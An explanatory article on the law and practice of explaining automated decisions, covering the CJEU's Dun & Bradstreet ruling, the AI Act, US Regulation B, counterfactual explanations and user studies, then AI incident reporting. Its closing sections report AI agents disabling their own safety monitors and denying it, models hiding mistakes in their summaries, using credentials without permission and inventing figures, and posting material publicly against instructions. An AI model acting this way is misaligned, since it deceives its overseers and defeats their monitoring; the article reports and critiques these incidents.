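Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave anyone a right to have a decision explained. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, partly because the right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that has no binding force. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached the opposite conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

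An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This explanation gave little detail, and it also seemed to be false, because according to the Austrian court that later heard the case, the score showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her for poor credit.

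Another Austrian court had found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce that decision, concluded that the company had told CK enough. She sued again, and the judge asked an expert what the company should have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

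The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the law just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are too complicated. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, but left that for the Austrian judge to decide.

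The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal, including why that profile differs from the score it sent her. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how.

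The ruling is less help to CK in checking whether the explanation is true. She has a separate right to see her own data, so she can check that they are correct. But she has no automatic right to see the other people's scores on the expert's list, so a regulator or court may have to check the explanation for her.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this rule because a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

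This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under an earlier CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A bank that has an employee sign each refusal to avoid the right may therefore only shift the duty to explain to the credit agency.

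The Digital Omnibus on AI does not change this right. In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed changes to the GDPR that would reword the rules on automated decisions and let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Borrowers should gain a more specific right from 20 November 2026, when national laws under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive are due to apply. These laws will let people ask for a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if an employee made the final decision.

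### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. If a loan officer refuses someone after looking at the platform's score, the bank would have to explain what part the score played and what else the decision was based on. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so people refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

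It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article is in the same chapter as the monitoring duty in Article 72, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the use of a high-risk system, and the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

A refused applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, so the bank's system is on the list no matter when its other duties begin. The bank could cite the exemption for systems on the market before the new dates. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, an applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR.

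### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the detailed rules, Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the refusal followed its internal policies.

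The bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender would break this rule if it cited a short time in the job when its model has no such input. The lender must name each principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. But it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against them. In the commentary's example, a notice can state "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

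The lender could therefore give the applicant "income" and "missed payments" as its reasons and say nothing more. The applicant would then know which records to check, but not whether they had come close to approval.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice of baseline can change which factor comes first, as the SHAP example showed. This hardly matters with two factors, because both go in the letter, but if a model has thirty factors and the letter has room for four, the choice can determine which ones the applicant is told about.

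Regulation B also includes a sample notice, Form C-1, with a checklist of reasons. According to the copy published by CustomsMobile, using the form properly satisfies the duty to state reasons. Ticking the item for an income insufficient for the amount of credit requested would mislead this applicant, because the loan model has no input for the amount. They might apply again for half as much and get the same −1.3.

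The CFPB (2023) stated in a circular that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist when none of its reasons fits. The bureau had also issued a circular on complex algorithms in 2022. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, its position there was that a lender can't excuse itself on the grounds that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). The center also explains how lawyers can still use them in court. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau said it wanted guidance only where it reduced the burden on companies, and was cutting enforcement back to what the law requires. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

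The regulation and its official commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, and neither contains an exception for opaque models, so a lender that can't find out why its model refused someone can't write a lawful notice. But the bureau now does less enforcement, so such a lender is less likely to get caught, and enforcement depends more on state authorities, other federal agencies and lawsuits by applicants.

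Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Orrick, in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), lists three main changes. None concerns refusal notices, but one affects what an applicant can do with a notice. The bureau removed the provisions that supported disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral-looking rule because it harms one group more than others. An applicant who learns that a factor works against people like them may now find that factor harder to challenge.

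### What would have changed the result

Paterakis and colleagues describe a common failure when engineers hand a model over to decision-makers. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential variables, but the decision-makers want to know how the prediction would respond to a change they could realistically make. Applicants who have been refused often want to know this too.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to their data that would have produced a different result. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The CJEU's suggestion of telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result closely resembles this proposal.

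To find the change, their method looks for altered data *x*′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered data, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs. The analyst increases λ until the score is close enough to *y*′. The last term, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real data:

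*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| ÷ MAD*ₖ*

The method divides the change in each input *k* by MAD*ₖ*, the median distance of people's values from the middle value. This puts income and missed payments on a common scale.

Each of these three changes would have led to approval for the refused applicant. The resulting scores are −1 + 2.8 − 1.8 = 0, −1 + 1.9 − 0.9 = 0, and −1 + 1.5 − 0 = 0.5. The last two columns show the distance *d* if the MAD is 1 for missed payments and either 10 thousand or 20 thousand for income.

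| Altered application | Score | Distance if income's MAD is 10 | Distance if income's MAD is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 56, 2 missed payments | 0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Income 38, 1 missed payment | 0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Income 30, no missed payments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

All three statements are true of the model. If incomes vary little among applicants, the method returns an income of 38 with one missed payment. If they vary more, it returns an income of 56, although nothing about this applicant or the formula has changed. In practice, most borrowers may have missed no payments. The MAD for that input is then zero and the formula can't be used for it, so the analyst has to invent another scale.

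Whoever writes the letter can also ignore the distances and pick any of the three. A lender might mention only the income of 56 to discourage another application, or only the missed payments to make the refusal look like the applicant's fault.

None of them gives this applicant an easy way to get approved. The applicant can't undo missed payments, though older ones won't matter if the lender counts only recent ones. Reaching an income of 56 would take a raise of 87%. There may be nothing the applicant can do soon, and if so, it is kinder to tell them than to suggest they keep trying.

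Knowing about a change that nobody can make can still help a person contest a decision. Suppose the bank recorded one of the missed payments by mistake. Correcting the record would raise the score only to −0.4, so the lender would still refuse. If both were mistakes, the score would be 0.5 and the refusal would be wrong. The applicant could learn from the letter that both payments are worth checking.

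### Objections to counterfactuals

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised this approach in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), arguing that such explanations are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold. Their objections also apply to the US list of reasons, since both methods include only a few factors.

One assumption is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. An income of 56 in the data could come from a promotion, a second job or a move to another city. The action may also affect other things the model uses, or other parts of the person's life. Someone who works more hours to qualify for a loan might lose a housing benefit.

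The method also assumes that the spread of the data shows how hard each change is. A raise of 8 thousand might be routine for a young engineer and impossible for a carer who works part-time, but the formula gives both the same distance.

If the lender retrains its model while the applicant saves and changes jobs, the income of 56 may no longer be enough. A model whose score sometimes falls as income rises might also approve someone with an income of 56 and refuse someone with 60.

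Researchers have found ways around some of these problems. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), by Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, describes a method that lets the analyst mark inputs a person can't change and rate how hard the others are to change. If the analyst marks missed payments as fixed, only the income of 56 remains. The method can also show that a person has no way to get approved, which is useful to a regulator. In 2020, Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan proposed giving people several quite different counterfactuals so they can choose the one that suits them. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that analysts should recommend actions and use a causal model to work out everything each action would change, but few lenders have such a model.

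Lenders could deal with the problem of time by promising to honour the figures in a letter for, say, six months. They would then have to make some loans that their new model rates as too risky, which seems fair when they have told someone to change their life.

Other objections are harder to meet. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender would have to know a great deal about a person's circumstances to give them useful advice, so an explanation meant to respect people's independence could require prying into their lives. Whoever chooses which factors the explanation mentions also has power over the applicant, and nobody checks how they use it.

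More helpful explanations also reveal more of the model. If the letter says that an applicant needs an income of 38 with 1 missed payment and 56 with 2, a reader who guesses that each missed payment adds the same amount can work out the whole rule, which is to approve people who earn at least 20 plus 18 for each missed payment. This lender can hardly give a good explanation and keep its rule secret. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct from a few letters.

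These objections are stronger against counterfactuals used as advice than against those used to describe a decision. "We would have approved the same application with no missed payments" is true whether or not the applicant can act on it, and remains true after the model changes. "Raise your income to 56 and you will get the loan" is a prediction about a future model and a future applicant. A letter can avoid most of these problems by using the past tense and giving more than one counterfactual.

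### Two letters to the same applicant

A lender could easily send this applicant something like the following:

> Thank you for your application. We used an AI system to score it on many factors and, unfortunately, your score did not meet our requirements. Your short time in your current job may have contributed. We suggest strengthening your finances before you apply again.

A better letter would read:

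> We have refused your loan application of 3 March. A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The program used two facts about you: your income, which we recorded as 30,000 a year, and your number of missed payments, which we recorded as 2. We count a payment as missed if it came more than 30 days late. Your income was too low for someone with 2 missed payments; you would have needed 56,000. With 1 missed payment, you would have needed 38,000. With none, we would have approved the loan at your present income. Please check both facts. If either is wrong, you can call our lending team on the number below, and we will correct it and assess your application again. Even if both are right, you can tell us why you disagree and ask a member of staff to review the decision. These figures describe the program we used for your application, and we may have changed it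 by the time you apply again.

The worst sentence in the first letter is the one about the job. The model never used that information, but the sentence sounds reasonable, so the applicant might stay another year in a job they dislike because of it. "A wide range of factors" is also false, because there were two. The remark about the score is true, but US law expressly treats it as insufficient. Nobody could say what "strengthening your financial profile" means or check whether it worked.

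Someone with the applicant's file and the formula can check every figure in the second letter in a few minutes. The applicant can check the important ones without the formula. The definition of a missed payment is especially useful. With this letter, the bank's customer in the earlier example could have seen that the platform had wrongly counted the payment made four days late, a mistake that three companies could not find even with all their logs.

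The second letter doesn't recommend anything. It gives all three counterfactuals, so the lender hasn't chosen the most convenient one, and the lender accepts that a careful reader could work out the approval rule. A lender that wanted to protect the rule could leave out the sentence about 1 missed payment, but that would hide how much correcting a single mistake would help.

A US version would also need the lender's name and address, a notice about discrimination and the name of the federal agency responsible. The writer would have more work with an opaque model that has 300 inputs. They would have to choose a few that mattered, run the model with those changed, and also try higher and lower values to check that the decision really does change at the figures given in the letter.

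### Whether explanations help people

Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people without expertise in machine learning. Most participants used a model's advice to make their own decisions, so their position was closer to a loan officer's than an applicant's.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every case, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

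People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its good advice any more closely than others did. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as one on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. This supports the CJEU's view that a formula isn't enough, because an applicant working through the weights may not notice that the income figure is wrong.

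*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of explaining an AI system's recommendations. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations, such as highlighted words. Working with the AI made people more accurate, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

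More recent work has found a similar effect with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, when they came with an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

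Explanations can also reduce this problem. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published five studies with 731 people in which an AI suggested routes through mazes. Explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong route when the maze was hard and the explanation made the route easy to check. Bansal's highlighted words gave people a reason to agree but no quick way to check the answer. By this standard, "we recorded 2 missed payments" is a good explanation, since the applicant can compare it with their bank statements.

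Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022) ran the closest test of counterfactuals like those in the second letter. They showed 127 people the decisions of a simple app that judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, some read causal explanations, which gave the reason for the result, and some got no explanation. They then predicted the app's decisions for new people. Those who had read counterfactuals predicted better than those with no explanation, but no better than those who had read causal explanations. However, they were more satisfied with their explanations than the causal group was, and trusted them more. A lender that chose between the two kinds by asking customers which they preferred would therefore pick counterfactuals, even though the study didn't find that they improved understanding more than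 causal explanations.

The results are similar in meta-analyses, which combine many studies. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations made no reliable difference. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Trust helps the applicant only if the system deserves it, and most of these studies didn't measure whether it did.

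The studies give a lender good reason to send an explanation that people can check, rather than assume that any explanation will work. They are weaker evidence about refusal letters, because an applicant who has just been refused a loan will probably read more critically than a volunteer guessing the price of someone else's apartment.

### Testing whether people understand

Many researchers still measure explanations mainly by asking people what they think of them. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, to a program for building models without programming. They tested it on 10 novices and 10 experts. At least 80% completed each task, such as producing and interpreting a plot. Participants gave the explanations a median of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for trust.

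The study reports that explanations made the model seem more predictable to people. But everyone received explanations, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers call the trust questionnaire's reliability questionable. Participants also couldn't independently check whether an explanation was accurate. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who complained of missing detail, though with ten people in each group the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the people least able to find a fault were the most satisfied. These ratings can help show whether people can operate the program, but not whether anyone understood the model.

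A lender can test readers' understanding by asking them to predict the model's decisions. After reading one of the two letters, they might predict whether the lender would approve each of these new applicants, all invented.

| New applicant | Score | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Income 45, 1 missed payment | 0.35 | Approved |
| Income 50, 2 missed payments | −0.3 | Refused |
| Income 36, 1 missed payment | −0.1 | Refused |
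| Income 35, no missed payments | 0.75 | Approved |

Anyone who understood the second letter should get all four right. Readers of the first letter can only guess, and they may ask how long each applicant has been in their job. A third group should read no letter, because people already expect lenders to prefer high incomes and clean records, so some would do fairly well without help.

An explanation needs to do more than help people predict an AI's decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's success at predicting an AI's decisions from its explanations nor their ratings of trust and preference showed which explanations would help them make better decisions themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants also got better at predicting the model but worse at correcting it.

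The lender should therefore also test whether people can find a mistake. It could give each reader a payment history and a refusal letter, and ask whether the refusal was correct. In half the cases, the history would show one payment two months late and one four days late, while the letter counts both as missed. In the other half, the letter would match the history. The lender needs both kinds of case because someone who objects to every refusal would find every mistake.

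If 80% of readers object to the wrong refusals and 25% object to the correct ones, the letter is helping them tell the two apart. If the figures for another letter are 85% and 80%, its readers are just angry, but it would look better than the first letter in a report that gave only the objections to wrong refusals.

The test doesn't need to be large. If 60% of people spot the mistake with the old letter and the lender hopes 75% will with the new one, about 150 readers for each letter would give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The readers should resemble real applicants, including some who have limited time or read the language poorly. If many miss the four-day payment, the lender can move the definition of a missed payment higher up the letter and test it again with new readers.

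## Reporting a model's behaviour to users, regulators and the public

When an assistant gives thousands of customers the wrong refund period, the company's explanation has readers who want different things. Customers want to know whether they lost money and how to get it back, a regulator wants to know whether the company broke a rule, and other developers want to know whether their own models might do the same. A refusal letter, by contrast, has one reader, who knows their own case and can check the facts in it.

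An incident report also has to explain more than one calculation. It has to give the rate of wrong replies, so somebody has to count both the wrong replies and the total. People usually ask for an explanation before the company knows the cause. Unlike a refused applicant, who can compare the letter with their bank statements, the public has little to check an incident report against, because the company at fault usually holds the logs, the prompts and the training records.

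### What companies must report, and to whom

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed its safety chapter, for their most powerful models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
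| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it once it has found a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later work on the cause. Overwriting the faulty version, for example, may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

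As with Article 72, it is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet, because it has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but depends on rules about high-risk systems that the Omnibus postponed (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025 (A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office will get those about systems it supervises, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

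The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the code of practice's safety chapter has applied since August 2025 and that OpenAI has signed the whole code. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they have signed.

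Under the code, the company must provide a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that produced them, including the inputs and any safeguard that failed. If it doesn't have some of this information yet, it must say so in the report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

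All these reports go to authorities, not the public, and California exempts its reports from public-records requests, so a user may never learn that one exists. Companies can also report more than they have to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the AI Act may not have required. Authorities can also question companies directly, as the Commission did in November 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

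The code's categories don't fit some behaviour well. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts to a German-language wiki that people had almost stopped using. The Next Web points out that this was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but didn't. It studies nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and discusses collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents. If a developer reports only harm, others can't learn from its mistakes until someone has been hurt.

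### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. The framework uses "misalignment" broadly, for behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and they put the case on one of three tracks.

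| Track | Kind of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed limit |

OpenAI doesn't have to publish every unusual output, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company's senior safety and alignment leaders judge the cases and that an employee whom they overrule can take the matter to senior leadership, so for now only people who work for OpenAI decide what counts. OpenAI says it leans towards publishing even when it isn't sure that a case is significant, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers,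 researchers and regulators.

Each incident report OpenAI publishes covers what happened, any harm it caused, how staff discovered it and how the company responded (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The company used to save up several cases for one report or add them to the documentation for a new model. It will now publish a case even if it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour.

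The third track is the weakest part of OpenAI's plan. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track, so the most serious case so far would have had no deadline. The company may publish a first notice while it investigates, but it doesn't promise to, and legal or security concerns can delay the details.

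Two of the first six reports describe models that wrote instructions into their own working summaries, in one case to hide mistakes. Another report describes a model that used a credential without permission and then made up the figures it couldn't find. The other three describe models that put files or messages where they shouldn't have, such as on public websites.

One of the uploads happened in October 2025, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* suggest that OpenAI's staff discovered it only on 25 May 2026, seven months later. A deadline for publishing can't shorten that delay in discovery.

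Newspapers also described this upload in two ways. Financial Express reported that the model had found the right answer and uploaded a file so that it could cite a source for it. The Indian Express, apparently describing the same case, reported that the model couldn't find the information and tried to cheat. The source is misleading in both versions, but they differ on whether the model had an answer. A company that wants people to get this right should write the two-sentence version itself.

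OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six reports as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. The warning is fair, but readers will still want to know the rate. In one report OpenAI counted 27 affected summaries. The fault would be common if OpenAI had searched 1,000 summaries but very rare if it had searched 10 million.

### Publishing before anyone knows the cause

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while working on internal coding tasks, had switched off or weakened tools that monitor for misbehaviour. One of them then told a programmer that it hadn't done so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company was still considering whether the models had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI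 misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation".

The events took place on 3 and 6 October, so OpenAI published within 12 business days of both. Other developers could immediately start looking for the same behaviour in their own agents, and researchers could suggest experiments to distinguish between the two explanations. For example, a developer could give agents many similar tasks and vary only whether an instruction could be read as a reason to disable a monitor. If agents disabled it about as often without such an instruction, eagerness to follow instructions would explain little of the behaviour.

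Publishing both explanations early also makes it harder for a company to pick the more flattering one later and present it as obvious. People who read only OpenAI's first account of ChatGPT's sycophancy may still believe that short-term feedback was the only cause.

Early reports have drawbacks, though. When a report doesn't explain a behaviour, journalists and readers tend to assume the most dramatic explanation, and a company can use "we are still investigating" to avoid further questions. Details can also help attackers if nobody has fixed the weakness yet. These are good reasons to leave out some technical details and to give a date for the next update, but weaker reasons to say nothing, since readers can take precautions against a behaviour without knowing its cause. For example, someone who runs coding agents can check immediately whether their monitors are still on.

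SB 53 may require a developer to report such a case even if it hasn't found the cause. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that removes its monitor and denies having done so meets part of that description. The developer is the first to judge the risk of catastrophe, and the public doesn't see its reasoning.

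### What outsiders could check about Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained odd behaviour by its chatbot Grok three times in 2025, and outsiders could test some parts of its explanations.

On 14 May, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some users had already asked Grok why it was making the remarks, and it replied that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. This roughly matched xAI's account, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour needs checking against other evidence. xAI didn't publish the altered prompt.

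On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's published prompts showed that the company had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it removed this instruction that day. Many people concluded that the instruction had caused the posts.

xAI's own explanation, on 12 July, blamed different lines. It said an update had brought outdated code into use for 16 hours, and that this code told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people. It had found these lines, it said, by removing parts of the instructions and running experiments. That is the right kind of test, but xAI published no counts from it. If its explanation is correct, everyone who had relied on the published prompts was studying the wrong line.

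Outsiders could still compare the explanation with Grok's public posts. TechCrunch quoted the historian Angus Johnston, who pointed out that Grok had started the antisemitism in one widely shared thread, with no earlier bigoted post to imitate. Copying users' tone therefore can't account for everything, though the line about not fearing offence could have influenced Grok without a post to copy.

The third case went better. Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own on a controversial subject. Simon Willison reproduced this in July and published the searches, which Grok displayed to its users. He found no instruction in the system prompt to run them, and suggested that the model connected its own views with those of the company's owner. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation.

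| xAI's explanation | What outsiders could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the prompt without authorisation (May) | Whether the prompts published afterwards contained a similar instruction | The altered text, who wrote it and whether anyone had approved it |
| An update brought old instructions back into use (12 July) | Whether Grok's posts fit the explanation, and whether the quoted lines have this effect on a version of Grok open to outside programmers | Which instructions the bot really received, and the results of xAI's experiments |
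| The model looked for the company's views because it had none of its own (15 July) | Whether the searches happen, and whether changing the question stops them | Which part of the training produced the habit |

Publishing prompts is useful, but a file on GitHub doesn't prove that the same text reached the model. Other code can add to it, which xAI said happened in July. A company could let an outside auditor compare the published prompts with a random sample of the complete inputs in its logs. This check would take far less time than a full investigation and would have answered the main question in both May and July.

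### The critics' case

Critics of company reports complain that companies choose what to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode, but only after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts and published a report on them. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI answered that it had treated the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report, adds that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outsiders discovered them.

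OpenAI's report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident ran to 37 pages, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that it left out the prompt the company had given its agents. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the prompt. The report also contained no code, unlike Hugging Face's report. Security can justify some of these omissions, but it seems a poor reason to withhold the ordinary instructions for a test. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reported on the incident at OpenAI's request, but they covered only one week of events.

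The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), whose author spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars, makes the more technical criticism that a July 2026 incident report from OpenAI didn't mention the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI reported that a model had posted results publicly although the company had told it to post them only internally. The model had followed an instruction to publish in the task's own materials. The Model Spec already covered this situation. Under its rules, the company's instructions rank above instructions found in a task, and models should ask before they do something they can't undo.

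That omission makes the report harder to use. If no rule existed, somebody has to write one; if the rule was untested, somebody has to write tests; and if the model failed the tests, the trainers have to change the training. The blog's author looked through OpenAI's public tests and found 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clauses about instructions that arrive through tools or about confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests, so the gap may be only in the public set. A report that named the rule and its tests would have settled this.

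The author also wants OpenAI to publish failure rates for different kinds of case, such as early and late in a long task, or reversible and irreversible actions. Readers can't tell from reports of separate incidents whether a repair worked beyond those incidents.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). His lawyers also accuse the company of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations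 affected, and that every major AI developer has this problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

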